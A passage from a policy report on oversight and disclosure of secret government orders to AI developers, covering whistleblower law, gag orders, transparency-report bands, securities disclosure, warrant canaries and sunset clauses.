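| Australian monitor | Classified material and compelled testimony, on laws in general | Fixed-term appointee outside the agencies | Ministers must publish an unclassified version |

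The British commissioner has the best combination of access and independence for overseeing an emergency order to an AI developer. The American bodies have published more revealing reports, but two of them depend on a president not removing their members.

### An employee who thinks an order is illegal

Suppose a secret order requires a frontier developer to make its model refuse to examine an encryption library, and an engineer assigned to the work suspects that officials have no power to demand this. The engineer would naturally go first to the company's lawyers, who could challenge the order. If the company would rather comply, the engineer needs someone outside the company to take the concern to.

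The engineer's position is easiest when the order is not classified, as with most export letters. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The engineer could therefore go to the Commerce Department's inspector general or a member of Congress without being liable for disclosing the company's trade secrets, though the company could still fire the engineer.

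Whistleblowers have only patchy protection against being fired. Federal law protects employees of government contractors who report wrongdoing, but mostly when it relates to the contract. An order that officials issue as regulators is unrelated to any contract, even if the company also sells to the government. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law. An order to make a model worse at finding flaws may not count as either. California's general whistleblower law is broader and covers reports to public agencies about violations of federal law, so it may be the best protection for an engineer in San Francisco.

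If the order is classified, the engineer can't show it to an ordinary lawyer, and telling a journalist could lead to prison. Employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send the concern to the intelligence committees. An engineer might qualify if their employer works for the NSA, but might not if the employer has only received an order.

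Even people who clearly qualify can wait much longer than three weeks. Someone in the intelligence agencies filed such a complaint in May 2025, but the Gang of Eight did not receive it until February 2, 2026. Three weeks later, the person still had no instructions on how to contact the committees securely, which the law requires the Director of National Intelligence to provide. Officials also cited executive privilege in refusing to show the eight the intelligence report behind the complaint, according to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). This account comes from two senior Democrats in a dispute with the administration, but the dates come from official correspondence.

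A separate criminal law punishes the disclosure of classified information about codes and code-breaking with up to ten years in prison. It exempts information given to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand". A developer's staff could thus safely tell a committee what the NSA had told them to stop doing if the committee demanded it, but an employee who volunteered the same information would be taking a greater risk. Lawmakers who suspect a secret request could reduce that risk by asking about it first.

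Two groups of employees are especially exposed. Employees with security clearances can lose their clearances, and often their jobs, and courts rarely review decisions to revoke a clearance. Foreign researchers depend on the government for their visas, and the June order barred them from their employer's models. Both groups include people likely to understand what an order does.

### The shortage of qualified overseers

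Anyone overseeing a classified order to an AI developer needs a security clearance, and at least one overseer needs to understand the model. Few people have both the clearance and the expertise, and most of them work for the agencies or the companies. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost a technical expert when President Trump removed three of its members, including Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist.

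The agencies are losing people too. The Brennan Center reported in June that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Center also doubted that the Treasury, which helps run the new testing process, has the expertise to lead the government's work on AI risks. The shortage may therefore affect the quality of the orders as well as their review.

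Hiring from frontier developers would bring in skill quickly, but those people may own shares in one company and hope to return to it. Britain gives the Investigatory Powers Commissioner a panel of outside technologists, so that one small group of experts can advise several judges and inspectors. The NSA was reportedly considering a rule that would require industry cryptographers to have clearances. This would increase the number of cleared experts, but it would also place many of the people best able to criticise the agency under its secrecy rules.

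Much of the work needs less technical skill than it seems to. The inspectors who audited the FBI counted letters, checked signatures and looked for an open investigation in each file, which they could do without knowing how telephone networks operate. An auditor with a security clearance and no knowledge of AI could likewise check whether anyone had signed an order to a developer, which law it cited, whether officials had written down their evidence before acting, and whether they had given Congress the same reasons they gave the company. Technical experts could then concentrate on whether the model was as dangerous as officials believed and whether the company had changed more than the order required.

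## What a company may disclose about an order

An employee who reports a secret order takes a personal risk that the company can often avoid. If the order isn't classified and has no gag provision, the company can publish it, as Anthropic did on the evening of June 12. American law on gag provisions comes mostly from surveillance, where they are routine.

### How a gag order works

The best-tested gag is the one that usually comes with a national security letter. The FBI must decide on the gag separately from its demand for records. The director, or an official at least as senior as a deputy assistant director at headquarters or the head of a field office, certifies that disclosure may cause one of four harms:

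- danger to national security
- interference with a criminal, counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation
- interference with diplomatic relations
- danger to somebody's life or physical safety

The company may then tell only its lawyer, the people it needs in order to comply, and anyone else the FBI approves. They must keep the secret too. Handing over a customer's billing records may take two or three people, but changing a model could involve engineers, testers and the support staff who answer complaints, so a gag would be harder to keep.

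A company that wants a judge to review the gag can file a petition or notify the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information*, the government then has 30 days to ask a court to keep the gag in place, and must give specific facts to support it. The judge "should rule expeditiously" but has no deadline, and the company must stay silent in the meantime. If the June order had come with such a gag and Anthropic had objected that night, the government could have waited until July 12 to file its first papers, 12 days after the controls ended on June 30.

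### Two rulings on gags

The procedure draws heavily on *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), a case brought by Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider in New York and had received a national security letter in 2004. At the time of the ruling, a company that wanted to challenge a gag order had to go to court itself. If a senior official certified that disclosure would endanger national security, the judge had to accept this unless the official had acted in bad faith.

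The appeals court struck down the certification rule and held that the government must go to court if a recipient objects. The government must also show good reason to believe there is "some reasonable likelihood" that disclosure would harm a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation. The judges suggested giving the company 10 days to object, the government 30 days to file and the court 60 days to decide. Congress adopted much of this in 2015 but left out the 60-day limit.

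The court noted that the FBI had made more than 40,000 requests in 2005, while perhaps three recipients had ever challenged a gag. Most recipients had little reason to, because their businesses did not depend on talking about FBI letters. A developer that had to switch off its main product would have a much stronger reason to challenge a gag, because its customers would demand an explanation.

Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, and the phone company CREDO Mobile challenged the gags on five national security letters in *Under Seal v. Sessions* (2017). The appeals court in San Francisco upheld the law. In *In re National Security Letter* (2022), an amended version of the ruling, judges Ikuta and Murguia explained that a gag restricts speech based on its content. The government must therefore satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrow restriction on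 speech. The judges thought the law met this standard because officials have to assess each recipient individually and a court can review the result.

That assessment can include the size of the company's customer base. If a company has millions of customers, disclosing that it received one letter might not alert the person under investigation, and the FBI could not properly certify the gag. A frontier developer could use this argument to disclose only that it had received an order. The argument would be weaker if the order had changed the model for everyone, because customers might work out what the order required.

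No court is known to have ruled on a nondisclosure requirement attached to an order to change an AI model. The law on national security letters covers only demands for records, so officials could not use it to stop a developer from disclosing an order to halt. They would need a new statute or would have to classify the order.

### Transparency reports and bands

Many technology companies publish transparency reports, which count government demands for users' data. They can give exact figures for ordinary police demands. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests in the first half of 2026 for data such as names and payment details, 146 for content such as conversations, and 28 emergency requests. For the previous six months, it listed 75 content requests and ten emergency requests.

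Until 2014, the government treated every company's count of national security demands as classified. After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, officials let companies publish ranges, and Congress put a version of this into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* gives companies four choices:

| Frequency | What the company counts | Width of each band | Lowest band |
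|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | Letters and surveillance orders separately, with extra detail on some orders | 1,000 | 0–999 |
| Twice a year | Letters and surveillance orders separately | 500 | 0–499 |
| Twice a year | All national security demands together | 250 | 0–249 |
| Once a year | All national security demands together | 100 | 0–99 |

A company that chooses the narrowest band must wait a year before publishing. For either of the two widest bands, the wait is six months for surveillance orders. It rises to 540 days for the company's first order concerning a particular product, so that a report doesn't reveal that the government has just gained access to it.

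Anthropic reports its national security requests once a year after a one-year delay, which matches the schedule for the narrowest band. Bands are informative about large numbers but nearly useless for small ones. Google, which uses bands of 500, reported 0–499 requests covering 31,500–31,999 accounts for one type of surveillance request in the second half of 2023. The account range is accurate to within 2%, but the request range shows only that there were fewer than 500.

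The lowest band always includes zero, so a company that has received no orders can't use the bands to say so. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, complains that the rules "do not work well for smaller companies". Its policy is to ask for court review of the gag on every national security letter it receives. Cloudflare and CREDO had raised a similar objection to the bands in court, but the judges declined to "quibble" over ranges that Congress had chosen.

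### Twitter's attempt to publish exact numbers

In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. Twitter wanted to publish exact totals, including any zeros, or at least narrower ranges such as 1–24. The FBI refused that September but allowed Twitter to write that "only an infinitesimally small percentage" of its users were affected. Twitter sued in October.

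In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), judges Bress, VanDyke and Bea ruled for the government. Jay Tabb, an FBI official, had argued that exact numbers of orders would show whether surveillance of a platform was rising or falling and which kinds of data the government was collecting. Terrorists and spies could then move to a safer service, he said. He also argued that other companies would want to publish the same details, which together would give adversaries a full picture of what the FBI could and couldn't see.

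The appeals court applied strict scrutiny but found the restriction narrow enough, relying mainly on classified statements that Twitter's lawyers never read. One of those lawyers, Lee Rubin, had passed the background check for a security clearance, but the government still refused to show him the evidence. It argued that he had no "need to know" because helping a private company sue the government served no governmental purpose. The government could refuse an AI developer's cleared lawyers for the same reason.

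The EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Twitter in court, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". The judges had read evidence that the EFF had not, so an outsider can't easily show that the ruling was wrong. But the figures dated from 2013, more than nine years before the ruling, and it is hard to see how they could still help many spies choose a messaging service. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

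### Why bands would fail for AI orders

Suppose that in one year, one developer receives two orders, two receive one each, and two receive none. Even with the narrowest band, all five would report 0–99. A company's report would differ only if it received at least 100 orders, or about two a week.

A report that a developer received 0–99 orders gives readers no evidence about whether it received any. Suppose a customer already thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer has received an order. Under Bayes' rule, the report should change that estimate only if the developer was more likely to publish it in one case than in the other. The developer would publish 0–99 whether or not it had received an order, so the customer should still think the chance is 30%.

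Exact counts can reveal which company received an order. If the government announces that it issued one order, and four of the five developers truthfully report zero, everyone knows the fifth received it, even if that company has said nothing. Before any company reports, there are 35 ways to divide three orders among five developers. If three developers report zero, only four ways remain. A sudden change in one of the other two companies' models might then identify a recipient.

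Attackers learn little from the name of a developer ordered to halt, because users will already have noticed the halt. But if attackers know which developer was ordered to limit a capability, they can compare its model's old and new answers on many subjects and look for the one it no longer helps with. In the encryption library example, this could lead them to the library. Tabb's worry about surveillance targets therefore has a counterpart for only some AI orders.

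### Alternatives to bands

There are at least three other ways to report AI orders:

| Method | What the public learns | Risk to security | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact company count after a delay | Which developers received orders, and how many | Low if defenders have fixed the flaw by then | Too late for most affected customers |
| Government total | How many orders officials issued to the whole industry | Can identify a company if the others report zero | Depends on honest counting and misses informal requests |
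| Prompt notice of the kind of order, without the company's name | That a capability limit, for example, is in force and under which law | Attackers have only a few models to test | Customers don't know whether it affects their model |

The length of a disclosure delay matters more for AI than for surveillance. The law requires companies to wait 540 days before publishing some surveillance counts, which is 30 times as long as the June controls lasted. With a delay that long, customers might learn why a model had changed only after they had stopped using it.

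The government already publishes exact totals for invention secrecy orders, including very small totals for individual agencies. This makes it hard to argue that a similar total for AI orders must always be secret.

But published totals can be unreliable. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) found inconsistencies in the FBI's figures on these letters. It also found that the government kept changing the format of its statistics and published them as scanned documents that researchers had to check by hand. With only a few AI orders a year, officials could list each one with its date, legal basis and type, which would make such errors less likely.

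A prompt notice without the company's name seems the best choice for a capability limit. It would let Congress, journalists and rival developers ask questions while the order still mattered, without telling attackers what to look for. For a halt, there is little reason to withhold the name. Officials would need to time notices carefully, though, because publishing one on the day a model changes would practically identify its developer.

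### What customers can demand

If no gag applies, the company decides how much to reveal about an order, unless another law or a contract requires disclosure. Anthropic had a strong reason to publish the June order because the order explained why its products had disappeared. But a company that quietly agrees to limit its model's capabilities may prefer not to tell customers that the model has become less useful.

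Customers can ask for disclosure in their contracts. Microsoft's standard data-protection terms for business customers promise to notify customers when a government demands their data, unless the law forbids it. A bank could ask an AI developer for a similar promise to report any change made to its model at a government's instruction or request, and to explain the change more fully as soon as the law allows. The words "or request" matter because an official's phone call does not legally prevent the developer from giving notice.

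These clauses would mostly help large customers. A small firm usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, which may let the developer change or withdraw a model without giving a reason. And a contract can't override a valid gag order, so the bank might learn nothing until the order ended. But a promise to explain later would give the developer a reason to keep a record of what officials asked for.

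### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to disclose certain information publicly, regardless of a customer's bargaining power. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the report must include any generally applicable restrictions on the model's use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain any material change to it within 30 days.

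A government order could affect these documents, but a developer may redact them to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers might therefore see that something was missing, and a later investigator could find out what it was.

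The encryption-library order might not trigger any of these requirements. The developer could carry it out by changing a filter, which may not count as a substantial modification, and blocking one subject might not count as a general restriction on use. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those incidents include certain serious harms and losses of control over a model, but not the receipt of an order. California exempts the reports from its public records law.

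The law's ban on misleading statements may be more useful. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. If officials had halted a model because it could help people build biological weapons, the developer would take a legal risk by telling the public its tests had found no serious danger.

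### What investors must be told

Publicly traded companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission and report certain major events within four business days on Form 8-K. Mining companies must use the form to disclose a federal order to withdraw miners from a dangerous area. The form has no equivalent item for an order that halts an AI model, but companies can use it for other important news. Nvidia did so after a 2022 government letter about its exports, warning that about $400 million in quarterly sales was at risk. After another letter in 2025, it told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion.

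A company doesn't have to disclose everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private investors can sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule over statements that an omission makes misleading, but not over pure silence. So a developer could say nothing about a secret order for a while, but if the order restricted a product, it could not tell investors that all its products were available without restriction.

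The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement leaves out a material fact that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated properly, so they will ask whether any government order restricts the company's products. An executive barred from disclosing such an order could not answer honestly and fully.

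Under securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. An order halting a developer's main model would nearly always be material, particularly if the company earned most of its money from that model, but an instruction to stop examining one encryption library probably would not be. Securities law is therefore least likely to expose the orders that users have the most trouble detecting. But it treats informal requests much like orders, because investors care about the effect on the business, not whether an official cited a statute.

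Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 contains a national security exception that excuses a company only from the duties to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. For the exception to apply, the head of a department or agency responsible for national security must issue a specific written directive under presidential authority, setting out the facts that justify it. The directive expires after a year unless renewed in writing. The agency must keep a complete file of its directives and send a summary to the House and Senate intelligence committees every October 1.

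President George W. Bush delegated authority over these directives to the Director of National Intelligence in 2006. Such a directive might let a developer disguise an NSA payment for pausing its cryptography research, but it would not let the company tell investors that the research was continuing.

Separate SEC rules prohibit companies from including classified information in their filings. The company instead files a statement from a government agency that the information is classified or that the agency has not yet decided whether it is. A developer would then not have to choose between revealing a classified order and breaking the filing rules. But if investors saw the agency's statement, they would know that the government was withholding something about the company they were about to invest in.

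The SEC's rules on cyberattacks show how disclosure could be delayed in a more orderly way. A company normally must disclose an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Attorney General can postpone this for 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, then for another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances for a final 60. Any longer delay needs the SEC's agreement. No similar procedure exists for orders to AI developers.

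A developer that received a material secret order shortly before selling shares would therefore have few good choices. It could ask officials to let it disclose at least the financial effect, or rely on the classification rules if they applied. Otherwise its lawyers would probably tell it to postpone the sale. A delay might make investors suspicious, but it would be safer than selling shares with a document the company knew was misleading.

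A company may still have to disclose an order after it has ended. In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, an appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as only possible when it has already happened. A developer in Anthropic's position after June could therefore mislead investors if it wrote only that a government "might" restrict its models. It would probably have to disclose that a government had already done so, that the Commerce Department could reimpose the controls, and what the company had promised to get them lifted.

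Executives who know about a secret order also have to be careful when trading their own company's shares. Prosecutors accused Joseph Nacchio, the head of the telephone company Qwest, of insider trading for selling stock in 2001 while he knew the company was likely to miss its targets. He said he had been optimistic because he expected secret government contracts. He claimed the NSA withdrew them after he refused a request he thought was illegal. The jury convicted him in 2007 without hearing the classified evidence, and an appeals court upheld the judge's decision to exclude it.

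## Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a statement, published on a schedule, that a company has received no secret orders. The company can say this because a gag order applies only once the company has received it. If a secret order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can guess why. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners once carried underground, which fell ill from carbon monoxide before the miners did.

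### How a canary works

The online storage company rsync.net has published a canary since 2006. Its *Warrant Canary* page (2025) shows the usual steps:

1. The company declares that nobody has ever served a warrant on it or its staff, or searched its sites in Denver, Zurich, Hong Kong and Fremont.
2. It adds fresh news to prove the date. The statement of July 14, 2025 includes Reuters headlines and the previous day's baseball scores, so the company can't have written it weeks earlier.
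3. It signs the text with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a forger without the private key can't produce a valid one.
4. It repeats this every week. After a secret order, it would publish nothing.
5. A reader notices that the latest statement is out of date and infers that an order may have arrived.

rsync.net warns that the scheme is "not infallible", because a signature doesn't stop anyone from forcing the company to sign a false statement. SpiderOak, another storage company, tried to make that harder in 2014 by requiring signatures from three people in different places. Officials would have had to coerce all three. The drawback is that one signer on holiday could set off an alarm.

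### From a mailing list to Canary Watch

Steven Schear proposed warrant canaries in 2002 on the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum about cryptography and privacy. He mainly wanted internet providers to be able to warn customers who were under surveillance. Some public libraries used warrant canaries the same year, because the Patriot Act let officials demand borrowing records in secret.

Apple made warrant canaries famous in November 2013, when it stated in a transparency report that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered business records. In September 2014 the news site Gigaom reported that the statement was missing from Apple's two most recent reports. Apparently hardly anyone had noticed its absence from the first of them. Readers suspected a secret order, but Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, thought it was probably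 a false alarm caused by a change in Apple's reporting format.

Reddit's case was less ambiguous. Reddit stated in its first transparency report that it had never received a national security letter or a foreign-intelligence order, then left the statement out of the next report, published in March 2016. Its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. In *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) took the omission as proof of a letter but complained that it was no use to anyone, because readers couldn't tell whether the order affected one user or millions, whether Reddit was fighting it, or how long it would last.

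Riseup, a volunteer group that runs email for activists, let its canary lapse in late 2016, which alarmed its users. In February 2017 it explained that it had obeyed two sealed FBI warrants. One concerned the contact address of a gang that extorted money by knocking websites offline, and the other concerned an account used for ransomware. The lapse had correctly signalled a secret order, but not one that most users needed to worry about. The canary had been so broad that Riseup couldn't renew it without violating a gag order. Its replacement covers only events that could endanger users' security and no longer mentions gag orders in general.

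In 2015 EFF started Canary Watch with four partners, including the Calyx Institute, which Nicholas Merrill had founded. It tracked these statements in one place, and its list grew from 11 canaries to almost 70 in about a year. EFF and its partners then closed it, saying it had achieved its goals, but they also described why monitoring was hard. Some canaries were text files and others were images. There were many false alarms because companies updated canaries days or weeks late, reworded them slightly, moved them to new addresses, or removed them and later put them back unchanged.

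Pinterest gave Canary Watch one of its clearer signals in 2015, when the company stopped reporting "National Security: 0" every quarter and began reporting the official band of 0–249 every half-year. EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* argues that publishing a band implies at least one order, because a company with none has no obligation to use the government's formula. That inference is fairly strong for a company that used to report zero, but weak for one that has always used bands, since it might use them whether or not it had received an order.

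### Whether a government can compel a lie

According to The Intercept's *First Look Media Publishes Warrant Canary, Releases AutoCanary* (2015), canaries rest on the principle that nobody should have to sign a document they know to be untrue. Two US Supreme Court rulings offer some support. The Court ruled in 1943 that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag, and in 1977 that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their licence plates. If the First Amendment protects people from having to express a view they reject, it should arguably protect a company from having to publish a lie.

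Wexler notes that, outside advertising and similar commercial speech, courts apply strict scrutiny when the government forces someone to make even a true statement for the sake of its message. She argues that a forced lie should face at least the same test. She suggests that officials might fail it, since they could restrict speech less by letting the company replace its canary with a reporting band.

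The government has a good answer, which Wexler acknowledges. When a company switches from reporting zero orders to reporting a range, it reveals that a first order has arrived, as Pinterest's readers noticed, and this may be what officials need to hide. Since Wexler wrote, an appeals court has also upheld the gags on national security letters under strict scrutiny. A judge who thinks secrecy important enough to justify silencing a company might decide that it also justifies forcing the company to post a false statement on its website, though many judges would find that more distasteful.

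Instead of ordering a company to lie, officials could wait for its canary to lapse and prosecute it for using a prearranged signal to break the gag. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, wrote in 2014 that every lawyer he had consulted expected removing a canary to have the same legal consequences as announcing the order. Schneier called canaries a "high-school trick" that would not fool judges, but admitted that they seemed to be working so far.

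Whether the US government can compel a company to lie remains an open question. EFF knew of no court that had upheld compelled false speech or ruled on canaries. People had expected the issue to reach court through a company fighting an order to keep publishing a false statement, but Just Security pointed out that Twitter instead asked for permission in advance. The government's eventual victory in Twitter's lawsuit therefore didn't settle the question.

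EFF advises companies with canaries to go to court when they receive an order with a gag, rather than simply let the statement lapse. It recommends leaving a few months between the end of the period a statement covers and its publication, so that a judge has time to rule. This delay could make a canary very slow. If a developer published its statement for April to June at the end of September, readers would learn of an order dated June 12 after 110 days, while the June controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days.

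Letting a canary lapse could be riskier after a classified order to an AI developer than after a national security letter. Employees with security clearances would have to consider whether the lapse disclosed classified information. Their lawyers would probably be reluctant to test that question in court, because the employees could go to prison if they lost.

In Australia, publishing a canary for at least some warrants may be illegal even if the company has received none. A 1995 law on intercepting communications prohibits disclosing the "existence or non-existence" of a warrant, and a 2015 law does the same for warrants to obtain journalists' communications records. The Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* cites Australia as a place where the usual legal assumption behind canaries fails. But Australia's 2018 law lets technology companies publish half-yearly totals of the orders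 they receive under it. A total of zero arguably counts, so publishing these totals might be a lawful but slow substitute for a canary covering those orders.

### What a missing canary implies

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 5% chance that a company received a secret order last quarter. If it did, there is an 80% chance that it removed its canary. If it didn't, there is a 2% chance that the canary disappeared anyway, perhaps because somebody forgot to renew it or redesigned the website.

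Among 1,000 such companies, 50 have received an order, and 40 of those remove their canaries. Another 19 of the 950 companies without an order lose theirs for unrelated reasons. Of the 59 missing canaries, 40 (68%) belong to companies with an order. Of the 941 companies whose canaries remain, 10 (about 1%) have an order.

In general, if *p* is the initial chance of an order, *d* the chance of removal when there is one, and *f* the chance of a false alarm, the chance of an order given a missing canary is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The result is very sensitive to *f*:

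| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of an order if the canary is missing | Chance of an order if it is still there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 89% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 68% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 17% | 1.3% |

Once the false-alarm rate passes about 4%, a missing canary is more likely to be a mistake than a signal. Canary Watch didn't publish a rate, but its experience suggests that many canaries of that period had a higher one. Updating more often can make the problem worse. A company with a 0.5% chance of missing any given weekly update has about a 23% chance of missing at least one in a year.

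The last column barely changes because a canary's value as reassurance depends mostly on whether companies that receive orders remove it. If only 20% did so, because the others were afraid or officials compelled them to keep it, a canary still in place would reduce the customer's estimate only from 5% to about 4%. If officials could compel every company to keep its canary, the estimate would stay at 5%.

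Customers of an AI developer may also find evidence of an order by testing the model. Suppose the canary is missing, the model's answers have changed without explanation, and such a change is three times as likely with an order as without one. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, the change raises the chance of an order from 68% to 86%.

### Designing a canary for an AI developer

No AI developer appears to publish a warrant canary. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* reports 0–249 national security demands for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 0–99 for 2024. Both ranges cover demands for users' data, so neither would change if officials ordered a company to alter a model. A feature request called *Warrant Canary*, which has the status "Backlog", proposes a canary for Venice, an AI service that advertises its privacy. The draft includes a monthly signature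 and a promise that Venice would shut down rather than obey an order to betray its users.

A better model comes from Sayari, which sells data on companies and their supply chains. Sayari's *Warrant Canary* (2026) contains ten separate statements, expires after 90 days, and warns readers that the removal or rewording of any statement may mean that it is no longer true. Separate statements let a company withdraw one without casting doubt on the rest. An AI developer could use four, each beginning "As of this date":

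| Statement | What its removal would suggest | What readers still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| No secret government order requires us to stop running, training or researching a model | Officials caused an outage or stopped a project | Which project, if no product has disappeared |
| No secret government order requires us to deny anyone access to a model | Some account closures or refusals were official | Whether the order affects a dozen people or a whole country |
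| No secret government order requires us to remove, weaken or not develop an ability | At least one model has a hidden limit | Which model and which ability |
| No official has asked us in confidence to do any of these things | The company has come under informal pressure | Whether the company agreed |

The first statement would add little for a model already on the market. On June 12, a script run by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was sending Fable the word "hi" about once a minute, and it recorded that the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm Eastern. The error message linked to Anthropic's explanation. The statement would be much more useful for training and research, where outsiders have nothing to test.

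The third statement would help customers most, but officials would have the strongest reason to object to it, because removing it could prompt attackers to search for the missing ability. Separate statements for cybersecurity, biology and other subjects would make that search easier. The developer should therefore use one statement for all abilities, even though customers such as hospitals and banks would like more detail.

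The wording must also account for orders that are already public. After June, Anthropic could not truthfully say that no government had ever ordered it to restrict a model, but it could still say that it was under no *secret* order to do so. It is harder to settle what counts as an order. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a commentary, complains that there is no public record of what officials demanded in the June negotiations. If officials made Fable's new cybersecurity filter a condition of lifting the controls, Anthropic might still say that no order had required it. The developer could define "order" to include any condition for granting a licence or ending a restriction, but a determined lawyer would probably still find a gap in that definition.

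Sayari makes its statements "to the best of our knowledge". That qualifier is reasonable for a company with many employees, but officials could defeat the canary by telling a few executives about an order and leaving out whoever signs the canary. The developer should require a signature from someone who would have to know about an order, such as the person responsible for releasing changes to models.

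A canary that covers only orders would also have stayed in place throughout the reported pause in cryptography research, because the pause was apparently requested, not ordered. Sayari's canary does mention informal requests, but only those to retain, intercept or share customer data. A broader canary can reveal an approach that has no legal force. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, removed one from its website in February 2024, and the public note accompanying the change cited a "voluntary enquiry from a state authority" that came with a confidentiality requirement.

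But frontier developers talk to officials so often that a statement covering every confidential request would probably disappear within weeks and never return. The fourth statement partly avoids this problem by covering only requests to halt, restrict or limit a model. Its more basic weakness is that the company could usually just announce such a request, since no gag applies. A company that keeps quiet to stay on good terms with officials has the same reason to leave its canary in place after a request, or not to publish one at all.

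A canary saying that a company has "never" received a secret order works only once. The company can't truthfully repeat the statement after the first order, so readers have no way to notice a second. A canary that covers only orders received in the latest quarter could return, but it would then reassure readers while an older order was still in force. A better canary says that the company is under no secret order "as of this date", because the company can publish it again when the order ends. Readers would still miss any second order of the same kind that arrived before the first one ended.

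Some companies might prefer a product that reveals a secret order without the company saying anything. Wexler calls this "disclosure by design". In one of her examples, an automatic alert tells users when anyone opens their data, and an outside firm regularly opens its own data to check that the alert works. The firm would notice if the company had switched the alert off. Wexler also predicted in 2014 that if Apple withdrew its claims about encryption, users might infer a secret order. Something similar happened in Britain in 2025, though the press had already reported the order.

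An AI developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each model's weights, filters and standing instructions. Any change would produce a new fingerprint, and customers could ask why it had changed. But developers adjust filters frequently, so most new fingerprints would have nothing to do with the government, and the false-alarm rate would be far above 4%. Customers would also have to trust the developer unless an independent tester could check that the fingerprints matched the system answering their requests.

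## Expiry, declassification and review after the crisis

A warrant canary can at best reveal to customers that an order exists. They may learn what it required, and whether officials were right to issue it, only after it ends. When they learn this depends on when the order expires, when any gag ends and when the government releases its records, each of which follows its own schedule. The June controls on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days and came with no gag, but the government is not known to have published the evidence behind them.

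American law already has a rule for each deadline, although none was designed for AI. The table applies each rule to an imaginary order dated June 12, 2026, and assumes that an FBI investigation began the same day.

| Clock | Existing rule | When it would run out |
|---|---|---|
| The order | An invention secrecy order lasts a year unless the government renews it | June 12, 2027, or any later anniversary |
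| The gag | The FBI reviews the gag on a national security letter after three years and when the investigation closes | June 2029 or when the case closes, unless the FBI keeps the gag |
| The record | Classification lasts ten years by default and normally 25 at most | June 12, 2036 by default, or as late as December 31, 2051 |

### When the order ends

A sunset is a date on which an order or power ends unless somebody renews it. Each invention secrecy order has a yearly one.

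The agency that requested a patent secrecy order can renew it each year by declaring that the national interest still requires it, and nobody outside the agency has to agree. In fiscal 2024 the patent office rescinded 40 orders, out of 6,155 in force when the year began, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If that rate applied evenly, about half of the orders would still be in force a century later. Some of the inventions may be that sensitive, but the figures suggest that agencies rarely reconsider an order when it comes up for renewal.

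As the encyclopaedia article *Invention Secrecy Act* explains, the rule that officials must renew orders each year also does not apply during a declared war or national emergency, when it might matter most. President Truman declared an emergency over the Korean War in 1950, and it stayed in force until 1978, so the rule had no effect for the act's first quarter-century. Many orders can still be lifted when a crisis ends. After the Second World War the patent office rescinded 6,575 wartime orders, although nearly 2,400 orders were active again by 1951.

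A year is too long for most orders to AI developers, and so is the 180-day limit in the covert-action rules. An initial term of two or three weeks would fit the June case better. Officials may need much longer to replace a broken encryption library, and in that case they could renew the order. Someone outside the agency that requested the order should have to approve the renewal, based on a new explanation of why the danger remains, because otherwise a short term will mostly add paperwork.

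Officials could also let an order lapse and issue a nearly identical one the next day. A useful sunset clause would therefore treat successive orders about the same model and danger as a single order, with one limit on their total duration.

### When the gag ends

In January 2014 President Obama promised that the secrecy of national security letters would not be indefinite. Congress told the FBI the following year to review its gags at appropriate intervals. The FBI's *Termination Procedures for National Security Letter Nondisclosure Requirement* (2015) set out the steps:

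1. The FBI's computer system alerts the agent when an investigation closes, and also at its third anniversary if it is still open.
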